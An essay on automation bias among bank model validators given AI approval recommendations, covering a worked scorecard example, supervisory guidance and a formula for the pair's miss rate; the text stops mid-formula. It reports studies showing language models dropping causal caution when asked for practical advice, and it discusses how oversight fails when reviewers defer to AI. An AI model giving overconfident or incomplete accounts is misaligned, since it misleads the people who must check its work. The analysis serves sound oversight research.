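# Automation bias among bank model validators who receive AI approval recommendations

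## Bank model validation and the AI approval recommendation

Model validation is the independent testing of the quantitative models that banks use to lend, set aside capital and measure risk. Validators work independently of the people who built the model, and a bank normally waits for their judgment before using it. AI systems can now do much of the same work, including reading the model's file, running tests, drafting findings and recommending that the bank approve or reject the model.

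Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output while giving too little weight to contrary information. The term comes from research in the 1990s on pilots and cockpit automation. In a bank, the worry is that validators, who are supposed to object to flawed models, may object less after receiving an AI recommendation to approve.

### A scorecard and its faults

The *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and the other US banking agencies issued jointly in April 2026, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic. Model risk is the potential for loss or bad decisions because a model is wrong or because someone uses a sound model for the wrong purpose.

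A credit scorecard is about the simplest example. It estimates the probability that an applicant will default, converts that probability into a score, and accepts applicants who reach a cutoff. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, built a synthetic one small enough to work by hand. The score depends on utilization, the share of available credit that an applicant already uses. The scorecard sorts applicants into three bins, split at 0.3 and 0.8, and each bin carries a weight:

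w = ln(share of good borrowers in the bin / share of bad borrowers in the bin)

A negative weight marks a bin that is more common among defaulters. The probability of default (PD) and the score follow from the weight:

z = −2.0 − 0.8w

PD = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

score = 600 + (20 / ln 2) × ln[(1 − PD) / (50 × PD)]

On this scale, a score of 600 corresponds to fifty good borrowers for every bad one, and every 20 points double those odds. The bank accepts applicants who score 550 or more, which means a default probability of about 10 percent or less. An applicant who uses 90 percent of their credit falls in the top bin, which has a weight of −0.4. That gives a default probability of 15.7 percent and a score of 536, so the bank declines the application.

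Now suppose the live system uses a weight of +0.7 for that bin. The same applicant comes out at 7.2 percent and 561 points, and the bank accepts. The design is unchanged, but one number in the software doesn't match the specification, so everyone in the riskiest bin now gets credit.

### The steps of a validation

A validation starts with the developer's file, which sets out the data, the method, the tests run and the known limitations. Alaghmandan and Streltchenko (2024), who work for Canada's bank supervisor but wrote in their own names, describe the practice in *Lessons From Model Risk Management in Financial Institutions for Academic Research*. They say the file must be detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the development from it. The validator reads it for gaps as much as for errors. One version of Ahmadi Achachlouei's scorecard comes with a study that gives counts by district,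 but no breakdown of districts by group and no evidence on how using district affects who gets accepted. Every number in such a file can be correct, so the validator finds the gap only by asking what is missing, such as evidence on whether district might be a proxy for a characteristic the bank may not use in lending decisions.

The validator next assesses conceptual soundness, or whether the design makes sense for its purpose. For the scorecard, a validator might ask whether utilization alone is a sufficient basis for a lending decision, or whether the borrowers in the old data resemble current applicants. The developer can help answer these questions, but a validator could not treat the developer as an objective or sole source under *Model Risk Management* (2021), a handbook that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) wrote for its examiners of US national banks. The OCC withdrew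 the handbook in April 2026 through a bulletin also titled *Model Risk Management* (2026), but the handbook remains a usable description of the work.

The validator then rebuilds the model from its documentation and compares the copy with the live system. Much of this can be done with deterministic tests, which are scripted, give the same result every time and use no language model. Ahmadi Achachlouei's test set has 40 inputs, including values at and just beside the bin edges and inputs that are missing or invalid. The wrong weight causes ten failures. The live system also wrongly puts an applicant at exactly 0.8 into the middle bin, which understates the default probability by 4.6 percentage points and raises the score from 536 to 547. Both scores are below the cutoff, so a test that compared only decisions would miss this second fault.

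Outcomes analysis compares what the model predicted with what borrowers did. In another version of the scorecard, the developer's note describes the calibration as acceptable, meaning that predicted and actual defaults roughly match. But in one segment of borrowers, the model predicted 20 defaults and 45 occurred. The scripted tests caught this only after the author added a calibration check for each segment. Until then, finding the fault depended on somebody looking at the figures and doubting the note.

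The validator writes up the defects as findings and rates the severity of each. No formula sets the rating, so the validator has to use judgment. A segment with more than twice the expected defaults is a minor problem if it accounts for a very small share of the bank's lending, but an urgent one if it accounts for half.

Someone then decides whether to approve the model, approve it with conditions, or reject it, but who decides varies. Alaghmandan and Streltchenko describe validators who approve models themselves and send flawed ones back for redevelopment. Under *Guideline E-23* (2025), which Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) will apply from May 2027, the reviewer passes the findings and an overall recommendation to a separate approver, often a committee. The approver may accept a model with known weaknesses if other safeguards compensate for them, or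 if the people responsible for the model justify its use. Under the OCC handbook, which was stricter in tone, a bank was to bar a model or allow it only under very tight constraints while significant deficiencies remained, and to reject it if they were too severe to address within the model's framework.

After a model is approved, the bank monitors whether it still performs as applicants and the economy change. If it no longer does, the bank may adjust or redevelop it, and a redeveloped model goes through validation again.

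### Three lines of defence

Banks often describe this division of labour as three lines of defence. Developers, owners and business users form the first line because they create the risk. Validators belong to the second line, which is independent risk management. Internal audit is the third. Under the Federal Reserve guidance, auditors generally evaluate whether the bank's model risk practices are rigorous and effective; they do not repeat the validation. The OCC (2000) had already asked internal auditors to verify that no model entered production without the validation unit's formal approval.

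Supervisors call the validators' task "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts with the skill, independence and standing to change a model. Independence here mainly means independence from the model's developers, and a validation team that runs its own AI tool remains organizationally separate from them. An auditor can easily confirm that a validator signed the report, but it is much harder to tell from the record whether the validator's own analysis supports that signature.

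### Where AI enters

Banks can use AI at each of these steps. *Agentic AI Systems Applied to tasks in Financial Services* (Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan, 2025) describes a validation crew built at the credit card company Discover from AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools. One agent checks the developer's documentation against a modelling guide. Another replicates the model, a third examines its conceptual soundness, and a fourth distorts the test data to see how the model performs under extreme conditions. A writing agent produces the report. A "judge" agent reviews the others' work and passes its recommendations to a human expert, who directs the process.

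Okpala and colleagues put the chance that an output falls short of expectations at 1 to 10 percent, and they give this as a reason to keep a human in the loop to review and approve outputs before the bank uses them. They ran the system on language models that are now several generations old, so the figure is a poor guide to current tools. Their reason for human review still applies, but only if the reviewer notices the bad outputs.

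Besides producing summaries, tests and draft findings, an AI can rate the severity of each finding and recommend a decision. An approval recommendation is the AI's proposal to approve, approve with conditions or reject a model, usually with the drafted findings attached. Unlike the other output, it covers the whole file at once, including whatever the AI never examined. A test result covers one point, such as whether the live system returns 561 where the specification gives 536, and the validator can rerun the test. A list of questions, such as whether defaults match predictions in every segment, leaves the answers to the validator.

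An AI draft might list three minor findings and omit the segment with 45 defaults. Without a recommendation, the list is merely incomplete. Adding "approve with minor conditions" at the top implies that no serious problems remain, which no single check can confirm. The recommendation also takes the same form as the one the validator must produce, so the validator can accept it with a signature but usually has to justify disagreement in writing.

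Ahmadi Achachlouei proposes a design in which AI agents may write claims, requests and tests, but may not write severity ratings or approvals, or close findings. No AI agent has yet run in it. The design would control what the AI can enter in the record, but it would have less control over what a validator infers from a fluent draft, since a page of mild findings can suggest approval without using the word.

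US official vocabulary for these systems has recently changed. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin dated 4 November, introduced a framework of the same name for examiners. In the framework, the OCC (2026) explains that "super intelligence" covers the technologies previously called "artificial intelligence", along with their promise and advancing capabilities. "AI" remains the more familiar term for them.

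### Automation bias and its neighbours

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. One is the error of commission, which means following wrong machine advice. Suppose the AI repeats the developer's note that calibration is acceptable and recommends approval. The validator has the outcome figures open and sees 45 defaults against 20, but assumes the AI allowed for the gap and signs. A validator also makes this error by sending back a sound model because the AI reported a harmless difference as a defect. Ahmadi Achachlouei planted differences of this kind in some files, for example a value that the live system encodes in a different but equivalent form.

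An error of omission means missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Here the AI's draft leaves out the district study. The validator carefully works through and resolves every drafted finding, but never asks for the missing breakdown by group.

According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), both errors arise when decision aids are imperfect. The review also covers complacency, a related lapse in which people handling several tasks at once stop watching the automated one closely. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. Validators' training may therefore not protect them, although this finding concerns complacency and did not come from banks.

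Anchoring is the influence of a first number or verdict on a later judgment. A colleague's draft or the developer's note can cause it, as can an AI recommendation. Suppose the AI rates the faulty segment as low severity, and a validator who would otherwise have rated it high settles on medium. The validator saw the defect and overruled the AI, so on paper the case looks like independent challenge, but the AI's rating still lowered the validator's. An AI recommendation can cause automation bias and anchoring at once, and a study that counts only whether people accept or reject the advice will miss much of the anchoring.

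Relying on a tool is not always bias. A validator who accepts the result of a well-tested replication script and spends the saved hours on the district study is using the tool well. Agreement with the AI therefore does not show whether a validator is biased. When the AI is right, validators will sign the same report whether or not they checked its recommendation, so the two groups can be distinguished only in cases where the AI is wrong.

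### Two questions

Giving bank validators AI approval recommendations raises the questions of whether they miss fewer defects with the AI than they would alone, and whether they still find the defects the AI missed. The catch rate on AI misses measures the second. It is the share of defects the AI failed to report that the validator finds.

The answers can conflict. Suppose a file has ten defects, and a validator working alone would find six. The AI finds eight, and the validator keeps all eight and adds none. The pair misses two defects instead of four, so the bank is better off, but the validator's catch rate on AI misses is zero out of two. A second validator finds one of those two but dismisses three of the AI's correct findings. That validator has shown some independence, but the pair ends up with six defects, no better than the human alone.

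Ahmadi Achachlouei met the same difficulty in working out how to credit an AI for what it adds to scripted tests. One reference policy, a simple program called the parrot, only restates what the tests report. It scored three out of five planted faults. After Ahmadi Achachlouei added the segment check to the tests, the unchanged parrot scored four out of five. The score of a validator who mostly confirms AI findings would likewise rise each time the AI improved, even if the validator had not.

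No published experiment appears to have tested either question with bank model validators. Most of the evidence has to come from people in comparable positions, such as those who see an automated assessment when they review code, papers or accounts.

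## What bank supervisors ask of independent challenge

Supervisors wanted independent challenge from validators long before AI could draft a validation report. Their documents explain the purpose of a validator's objection and what gives it weight, but they are not evidence that validators meet these expectations.

### Incentives, competence and influence

For fifteen years, the main US text was guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011, usually known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017. The regulators made effective challenge a guiding principle and said it depends on incentives, competence and influence.

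Validators have a stronger incentive to challenge a model when they work apart from its developers and when the bank's pay and culture support them. They also need the technical competence to criticize the model and enough influence that the bank acts on their criticism. That influence comes from formal authority, standing in the organization and the support of senior managers. A competent validator would notice that the scorecard predicted 20 defaults in a segment where 45 occurred, and one with the right incentives would report the gap even a week before launch. If the validator lacks influence, the bank may launch the model anyway.

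The regulators wanted independence because it would give validators the right incentives. Validators were generally to have no stake in whether the model passed. Separate reporting lines could help, but independence was to be judged by "actions and outcomes". Developers could even do some of the validation work, provided that an independent party reviewed it critically and did additional work. That provision wasn't written with AI in mind, but it applies fairly well to AI recommendations. It implies that when someone else has done the testing, the reviewer has to do more than read the results. A validator who checks each finding in an AI draft and then signs has done the critical review but none of the additional work.

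SR 11-7 also suggested that a bank might demonstrate influence by pointing to actual cases where validation had led it to change a model. AI makes that record harder to interpret. A bank might show that validation led it to change thirty models last year, when the AI had proposed all thirty changes and the validators had passed them on. The models may well be better, but nobody could tell from the record what the validators would have done about a defect the AI missed.

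### The guidance of April 2026

The three agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve attached the new text to letter SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC issued it through Bulletin 2026-13.

The agencies kept effective challenge but dropped incentives from its definition, which now consists of expertise, independence and standing. They mention incentives only in a passage on governance, which describes misaligned incentives between development and validation groups as a possible conflict of interest.

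This matters more once AI is involved. An AI recommendation changes validators' incentives by making it easier to agree than to disagree, but it doesn't affect their separation from the developers, their expertise or their standing. A bank could therefore find that its validators meet every part of the new definition and still miss the change in their incentives.

The agencies also write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure. A bank could cite this to defend its use of AI, since a tool that runs more tests than the team ever managed arguably makes the review more rigorous. But an examiner could also cite it against the bank, because having a separate validation department proves little if its staff approve whatever the AI drafts. The agencies do not provide the measure of rigour needed to settle the argument,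 though an obvious candidate is the share of problems missed by the AI that validators catch.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, although it may also matter to smaller banks with many or complex models. It contains no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that they will not criticize a bank for not following it. In a footnote, they keep the power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor model risk management. An examiner who found validators signing AI drafts unread would therefore have to show that the practice was unsafe or unlawful, not just that it departed from the guidance.

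Banks may still feel pressure to comply. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes that SR 11-7 was also called guidance, but that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded it was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The article predicts that examiners will keep asking banks what their effective challenge is.

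On the same day, the OCC also rescinded the examiner handbook and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models, so examiners lost guidance written specifically for scorecards. In 2025, the OCC had already told community banks that its model risk guidance did not require annual model validation.

The agencies accept that a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete, as long as it pays more attention to the model's limitations and considers controls such as limits on use. This could help a validator who has doubts and a deadline. The bank could launch the scorecard for small loans while the validator investigates the segment with 45 defaults, which is safer than having the validator sign the AI's draft to meet the deadline.

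### The scorecard is covered and its AI reviewer is not

The April guidance applies to the scorecard but probably not to the AI that recommends approving it. The scorecard fits the agencies' definition of a model. In a footnote, however, the agencies exclude generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy, because they consider both novel and changing quickly. Conventional machine learning models remain in scope, but an AI that reads a model file, runs tests and drafts a verdict is likely to be both generative and agentic.

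The principles on validation, monitoring and documentation apply when a bank changes one weight in the scorecard, but not when a vendor updates the language model behind the AI reviewer and the new version stops comparing defaults segment by segment. Yet the vendor's update could do more damage, because a wrong weight affects one scorecard, while a check the AI fails to make can affect every model it reviews. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies describe it as sound practice to consider shared data, assumptions and methods that could harm several models at once. A bank would be wise to apply the same thinking to its AI reviewer, but would be doing so on its own initiative.

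The agencies say a bank's own risk management should guide its controls on tools that the guidance does not cover. So the bank has to decide whether the AI may recommend approval, when the validator sees the recommendation, and who retests the AI after an update. According to the American Banker article, it was right to remove a framework that did not fit generative AI, but dangerous to do so without a replacement. In April the agencies said they planned to request information on model risk management, including banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

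The exclusion covers only the tool. The scorecard's validation stays within the guidance even when an AI does most of the work, so sound practice still calls for effective challenge. The agencies describe those who provide it as "individuals", which most naturally means that a person must supply the challenge. They do not specify how much of the analysis that person may delegate.

Under the provision that comes closest to covering AI reviewers, a bank that uses external resources to manage model risk should oversee them properly and fit their work into its wider processes. A bank that treated its AI reviewer like a consultancy would have to name someone to oversee the AI. The obvious choice is the validator who receives its drafts, but then overseeing the AI and challenging the model would both depend on the same person's attention.

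### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC addressed part of this gap on 4 November 2026 with the framework in Bulletin 2026-54, which is mainly about generative and agentic AI. The framework's sixteen components include human review, model risk management and independent challenge.

The OCC's supervisory framework on super intelligence sets no expectations for banks. The OCC intends it as a resource for examiners and does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks will probably still read it closely. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), treats it as an indication of what examiners may consider.

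According to Morrison Foerster, the framework covers human in the loop and also "human on the loop", in which a person monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. A bank may choose the level of human involvement based on the potential consequences, the AI's autonomy, the volume of work and how easily it could reverse a mistake. Those factors favour human approval of a validation report. The volume is low, and a bad approval is only partly reversible, because the bank can withdraw a faulty scorecard but has already made the loans.

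The OCC suggests that some established model risk principles may be instructive for AI. Banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their model risk work to how quickly the AI changes, how much its output varies and how much it relies on outside suppliers. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. An AI reviewer that judges 98 of 100 files correctly has an excellent average, but the validator's independence matters for catching its mistakes on the other two.

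The framework places independent challenge in the same component as internal audit, in a group called "assurance", which concerns evidence that controls continue to work. The April guidance applies challenge to the model itself. A bank with an AI reviewer needs both kinds, so one person has to challenge the scorecard and another has to check that the first person's review of AI drafts has not become routine.

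The framework's approach to risk ratings could lead a bank to underrate the risk of an AI that writes validation findings. The OCC suggests that a bank may rate an AI use by its potential consequences, the transfer of agency to the AI and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. It says, for example, that a simple agent with authority to initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model limited to internal drafting. An AI that writes validation findings is much like the drafting model. It has little formal agency and a human signs every report, so a bank might well give it a low rating. But that rating would assume that the human oversight works, which automation bias puts in doubt. Judged by consequences alone, the AI deserves roughly the same rating as the models it reviews.

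The OCC used AI to help produce the framework and discloses in a footnote that a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content. Readers cannot tell how much of the text the reviewer changed, or whether the reviewer looked for anything the AI had left out. A validation file that records only the validator's approval has the same weakness.

### Britain, Canada and the European Union

In Britain, an AI reviewer would probably count as a model itself. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published Supervisory Statement 1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks*, in 2023. It took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use internal models for regulatory capital. The PRA's definition of a model allows for qualitative output, which could include a drafted finding or a verdict. One of the statement's five principles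 is that validation should provide ongoing, independent and effective challenge.

Banks already apply the statement to generative AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a June meeting of practitioners and academics, who did not speak for the Bank. Members reported that generative AI systems are often classified as high risk under SS1/23, which may make it harder for banks to keep their controls proportionate.

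If the AI reviewer is a model, somebody has to validate it, and firms doubt that the usual methods will work. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports discussions with regulated firms in late 2025. Several participants called SS1/23 pragmatic, but several also expected the traditional approach to validation to become unsustainable as generative and agentic systems spread. They thought firms could no longer realistically rely on understanding how a complex AI turns inputs into outputs, and they wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring the results of the whole system. Firms have an interest in lighter validation, so their view should be discounted somewhat. Still, testing results makes sense for an AI reviewer if the "whole system" includes the validator. Firms would then test whether the validator and the AI together find the defects in a file, and whether the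 validator finds any that the AI missed.

Participants also described second-line risk teams, where validators work, as cautious enough about AI to delay its deployment. Caution about another department's AI does not necessarily mean that validators are unlikely to defer to a tool that shortens their own work.

The PRA has not signalled new rules. In its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank of England tells Parliament's Treasury Committee that existing regulation is flexible and focused on outcomes, and promises to act when justified.

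Canada's Guideline E-23, which is not yet in force, explicitly includes AI and machine learning methods in its definition of a model, so it appears to cover both the scorecard and the AI reviewer. It also provides for a separate approver, who is a useful second reader, but less so if the human reviewer has simply adopted the AI's recommendation. The approving committee might then count the AI and the human reviewer as two opinions, although only the AI had examined the whole file.

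Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on the output, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision. Validators who receive AI approval recommendations are in this situation.

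However, Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, and a validation assistant probably isn't one. In lending, the Act's high-risk list covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or establishes their credit scores. A scorecard built with machine learning would normally qualify, though a three-bin scorecard might be too simple to count as AI. The validation assistant may use borrowers' records to test the scorecard, but its purpose is to evaluate the model, not the borrowers' creditworthiness. Article 14 could apply if the bank used the same system to score applicants.

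Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses the loan officer who might trust a credit scorecard too much, but apparently not the validator who might trust an AI's recommendation to approve it. US guidance also covers the scorecard but not the AI that reviews it, although for a different reason. As adopted, the EU Act set August 2026 as the start date for duties on high-risk systems such as the scorecard, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 at the latest.

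### The dispute over human in the loop

Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, had questioned whether human approval of AI output is a good safeguard. They suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important.

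An AI agent may take many steps in the time a person needs to check one, and the firms at the Bank of England's roundtables thought agentic AI challenged the whole concept of a human in the loop. Consortium members observed that firms rely widely on this approach even though it may not be practical everywhere. As an alternative, they suggested more "wargaming", which means simulating bad outcomes and unexpected inputs to see how a system responds. A more basic doubt is whether people who must approve AI output catch its errors, a question for the field evidence on mandated human oversight.

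The objection that human review is too slow is weaker for model validation than for payments or customer service. In its June 2026 consultation on sound practices for AI, the FSB suggested that human approval of every decision might suit situations where accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving a health insurance claim. Approving a lending model is similar, because a bank may use the model for years and an extra day of checking is a short delay by comparison.

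Holding executives accountable may encourage them to demand better validation, but it cannot replace the validation itself. British rules already make named senior managers responsible for their parts of a bank. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard argues that this regime does not fully address AI tools that are increasingly able to make decisions autonomously. In model validation, a further difficulty is that the accountable executive learns about a model's faults mainly from the validation report. If both the AI and the validator miss a faulty segment, the executive is accountable for a problem that nobody has reported.

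Merkeviciute, an official at the European Banking Authority, stresses in Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) that human bankers should always be able to explain to customers and regulators how the bank uses AI. A validator who has read only the AI's summary could report its recommendation but would struggle to explain why a scorecard deserved approval.

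The FSB consultation took a position between the two camps. It supported human oversight provided that the overseers have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene, criteria close to SR 11-7's competence, influence and incentives. It named automation bias as a problem and proposed countering it with performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions. It also suggested that firms track when people override the AI's recommendations and investigate anyone who consistently approves them.

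Those measures would bring back the incentives that the US agencies dropped from their definition, but they need careful design. A bank that rewards overrides may get needless objections to sound models. Agreement with the AI does not by itself show that a reviewer is poor, so the bank can reward good oversight only if it knows of some cases in which the AI was wrong.

The FSB published its final report on 15 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the report contains twelve voluntary practices, the tenth of which is human oversight. The report also lists deskilling among the risks of AI. For validators, this would mean gradually losing the skills they need to challenge models, for instance because they no longer rebuild models themselves.

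Two respondents to the FSB's work raised the question of what a reviewer should be independent from. Certavixx Technologies, a company that proposes its own approach to AI assurance, warned that human oversight can exist formally while declining into routine approval. It added that when one AI checks another, shared models or data can remove effective challenge without anyone noticing. Shankar S, an individual, argued that the FSB had left out the most important criterion, whether the oversight is independent of the system it oversees. Shankar S cited the FSB's own example of a person who steps in when the AI reports low confidence, an arrangement in which the AI determines when a human reviews its work.

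This objection applies to validation. Suppose a bank asks its validators to concentrate on the findings that the AI marks as uncertain. If the AI never checked whether district might be a proxy for a protected characteristic, it has no finding to mark, and nothing prompts the validator to look. The validator is independent of the scorecard's developers but depends on the AI to know where the problems are. SR 11-7 described independence as separation from a model's development and use. The 2026 definition calls only for enough independence to maintain objectivity and doesn't specify from whom, so an examiner could reasonably take it to include independence from the AI.

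## Theory: why reviewers defer and what deference costs

Psychologists and economists have proposed several explanations for why people defer to automated advice. Each predicts a different pattern of missed defects, and a remedy for one cause of deference may not affect another.

### Why validators might defer

The simplest explanation for deference is that it saves effort. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, connect automation bias to the "cognitive miser" hypothesis that people use as little mental effort as they can. They add that undue trust becomes more likely as automated output gets harder to verify. If so, validators will check the AI's claims when that takes little effort and otherwise defer to it. For example, rerunning 40 test inputs takes minutes, but finding out whether district is a proxy for a protected characteristic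 could take days and require new data. A validator would therefore be more inclined to let that question go if the AI had not raised it.

The AI's prose can also make checking seem unnecessary. Okumura (2026) notes in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* that fluent explanations make advice more credible. Okumura also tested how four leading language models handled evidence too weak to establish a cause. They withheld a causal judgment in at least 91.7 percent of trials when the request called for academic scrutiny, but in at most 18.3 percent when it called for practical advice. An AI asked to recommend a decision on a model might likewise leave out warnings it would include in a plain critique of the file, giving the validator fewer reasons to look further.

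Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* explains both problems mainly in terms of attention. If complacency affects validators as it does other busy people, a validator with five open files would look least closely at the ones the AI has approved. The review also concludes that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it, so a memo telling validators to stay sceptical would probably achieve little. A lighter caseload might help more, although Romeo and Conti report that the bias also occurs in people with a single task. They also report that people trust a system more when it is reliable and less after it fails, especially the first time. If so, validators would probably pay less attention over a long run of correct recommendations and more, at least for a while, after a conspicuous mistake.

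One social explanation for deference is diffusion of responsibility, in which people who share a task often do less of it because each assumes that someone else will catch what they miss. A validator could rely on the AI or the approving committee in this way. If this explanation is right, validators will check less when a committee reads their reports than when they alone answer for the result, even if the AI and the workload stay the same. However, psychologists developed the idea by studying groups of people, and a validator may not think of software as sharing the blame.

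Anchoring can affect even validators who check everything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people saw a risk score before deciding. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and they anchored on it. Validators' severity ratings should similarly drift towards the AI's, whether the AI's are higher or lower, so an AI that is too harsh would produce reports that are too harsh. Closer checking might reduce the drift, but the validator would still have seen the AI's rating.

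Finally, people miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarizes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 percent of targets when targets were present in 50 percent of cases, and 30 percent when they were present in 1 percent. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports the same effect in specialists, who missed 30 percent of cancers at the low rate typical of a clinic but only 12 percent of the same cancers when cancers were common. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, explains that people looking for rare targets seem to demand stronger evidence before reporting one and to give up sooner.

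Defective models are rarer among those an AI reviewer approves than among all those it reviews. Suppose 20 of 100 models are defective, and the AI flags 16 of them and no sound ones. The validator then receives 84 approval recommendations, four of them wrong, so the share of defective models falls from 20 percent to about 5 percent. If the AI flagged 19 of the defective models, only one of 81 approvals would be wrong. Because of the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, the validator should find a smaller share of the remaining defective models even while trying to check every one.

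The low-prevalence effect may be weaker in a bank than in a clinic. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the frequency of targets in cancer screening and airport baggage checks well below 1 percent. Validators also have more time than baggage screeners, and fatigue does not affect scripted tests. The effect should matter most for defects that no scripted test covers, such as the missing district study.

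### The pair's miss rate

A short formula connects these causes to the number of defects that a bank misses. Let m_A be the AI's miss rate and m_H the validator's miss rate on defects that the AI missed. Let a be the chance that the validator adopts an AI approval without checking it. Then:

pair's miss rate = m_A × [a + (1 − a) × m_H]

The AI and the validator together miss a defect only if the AI misses it first. The validator then either adopts the approval unchecked or checks the model and finds nothing. The formula assumes that each defective model has one defect and that the validator upholds everything the AI flags.

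The catch rate on AI misses follows from the same quantities:

catch rate on AI misses = (1 − a) × (1 − m_H)

Effort-saving, wandering attention and diffusion of responsibility mainly raise a. The prevalence effect raises m_H. Anchoring on severity affects neither term, because the formula counts a defect as found even if the validator underrates its severity.

If an AI finds 80 percent of the same 20 defective models and a validator finds 70 percent, the AI alone misses four and the validator alone misses six. A validator who independently checks every model the AI approves finds 2.8 of the AI's four misses on average, so the pair misses 1.2. If the validator accepts 60 percent of approvals unchecked, the validator finds only 1.12 and the pair misses 2.88. With full deference, the validator finds none and the pair misses the same four as the AI.

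The bank is better off in all three cases than with the validator alone, even though the share of the AI's misses that the validator catches falls from 70 percent to 28 percent to zero. A bank that tracked only total detection would record an improvement while independent challenge disappeared.

The formula is less favourable if the validator and the AI have the same blind spots, and there is some reason to expect that they do. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a 2025 study of people who rated examples with and without AI help, found that unaided raters did worse on the examples the AI got wrong. Suppose the validator still finds 14 of the 20 defects alone, but only 35 percent of the four the AI missed. Most of the validator's finds then duplicate the AI's, and independent checking adds just 1.4 defects. Together they miss 2.6 defects, or 3.44 if the validator adopts 60 percent of the AI's approvals.

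| AI finds | Validator finds, of the AI's misses | Pair misses at a = 0 | At a = 0.6 | At a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 1.2 | 2.88 | 4 |
| 80% | 35% | 2.6 | 3.44 | 4 |
| 60% | 70% | 2.4 | 5.76 | 8 |

The last row shows how an AI can make the bank worse off. An AI that finds only 60 percent of defects misses eight, two more than the validator alone. Independent checking reduces the pair's misses to 2.4, but this advantage shrinks as deference grows and disappears once a exceeds about 0.64. With shared blind spots, the limit is about 0.29. Under the formula's assumptions, the pair can do worse than the validator alone only if the AI is the weaker reviewer. A bank therefore needs to test both the AI and the validator on its own files to tell how much deference would make the pair worse than the validator alone.

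### Rational reliance and bias

A validator who accepts an AI approval recommendation without checking it may be behaving sensibly, but researchers disagree about where sensible reliance ends. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a strict definition, under which people rely on AI appropriately if they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. By this definition, someone who accepts everything a highly accurate system recommends is only complying with it, even if the results are good.

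Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that reliance should be measured as the share of disagreements between person and AI in which the person goes with the AI, not by whether each accepted recommendation turned out to be right. The appropriate share is the one a rational decision-maker with the same information would choose, and a person who exceeds it is over-relying. On this view, a validator who cannot tell the AI's good approvals from its bad ones may be right to accept them all.

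Guo and colleagues' definition is the better test of bias because it doesn't blame validators for errors they had no way to see. But it is a poor test of effective challenge, because supervisors ask for critical analysis and a validator who rationally accepts every recommendation provides none. The definition also requires validators to form a judgment before they see the AI's, so a bank cannot use it to measure reliance when validators read the recommendation first.

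Guo and colleagues also distinguish the loss caused by relying on the AI too much or too little from the loss caused by relying on it in the wrong cases. In the example, a validator who checks a random 40 percent of the 84 approvals will open 1.6 of the four defective files on average and catch 1.12 defects. Another validator, who knows that the AI is weak on missing evidence, spends the same effort on files where that matters and catches 2.8 defects on average if all four defective files are among them. Both accept 60 percent of approvals unchecked, but the formula uses the rate at which they do so when the model is defective. Cachon, in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, describes knowing when to let the AI take a task as a skill distinct from reviewing or fixing its output.

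How much checking is worth doing depends on its price. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which the chance of having found a defect rises quickly at first and then levels off. Checking pays only if the share of defective outputs, q, exceeds a threshold:

threshold = κ / (c − R)

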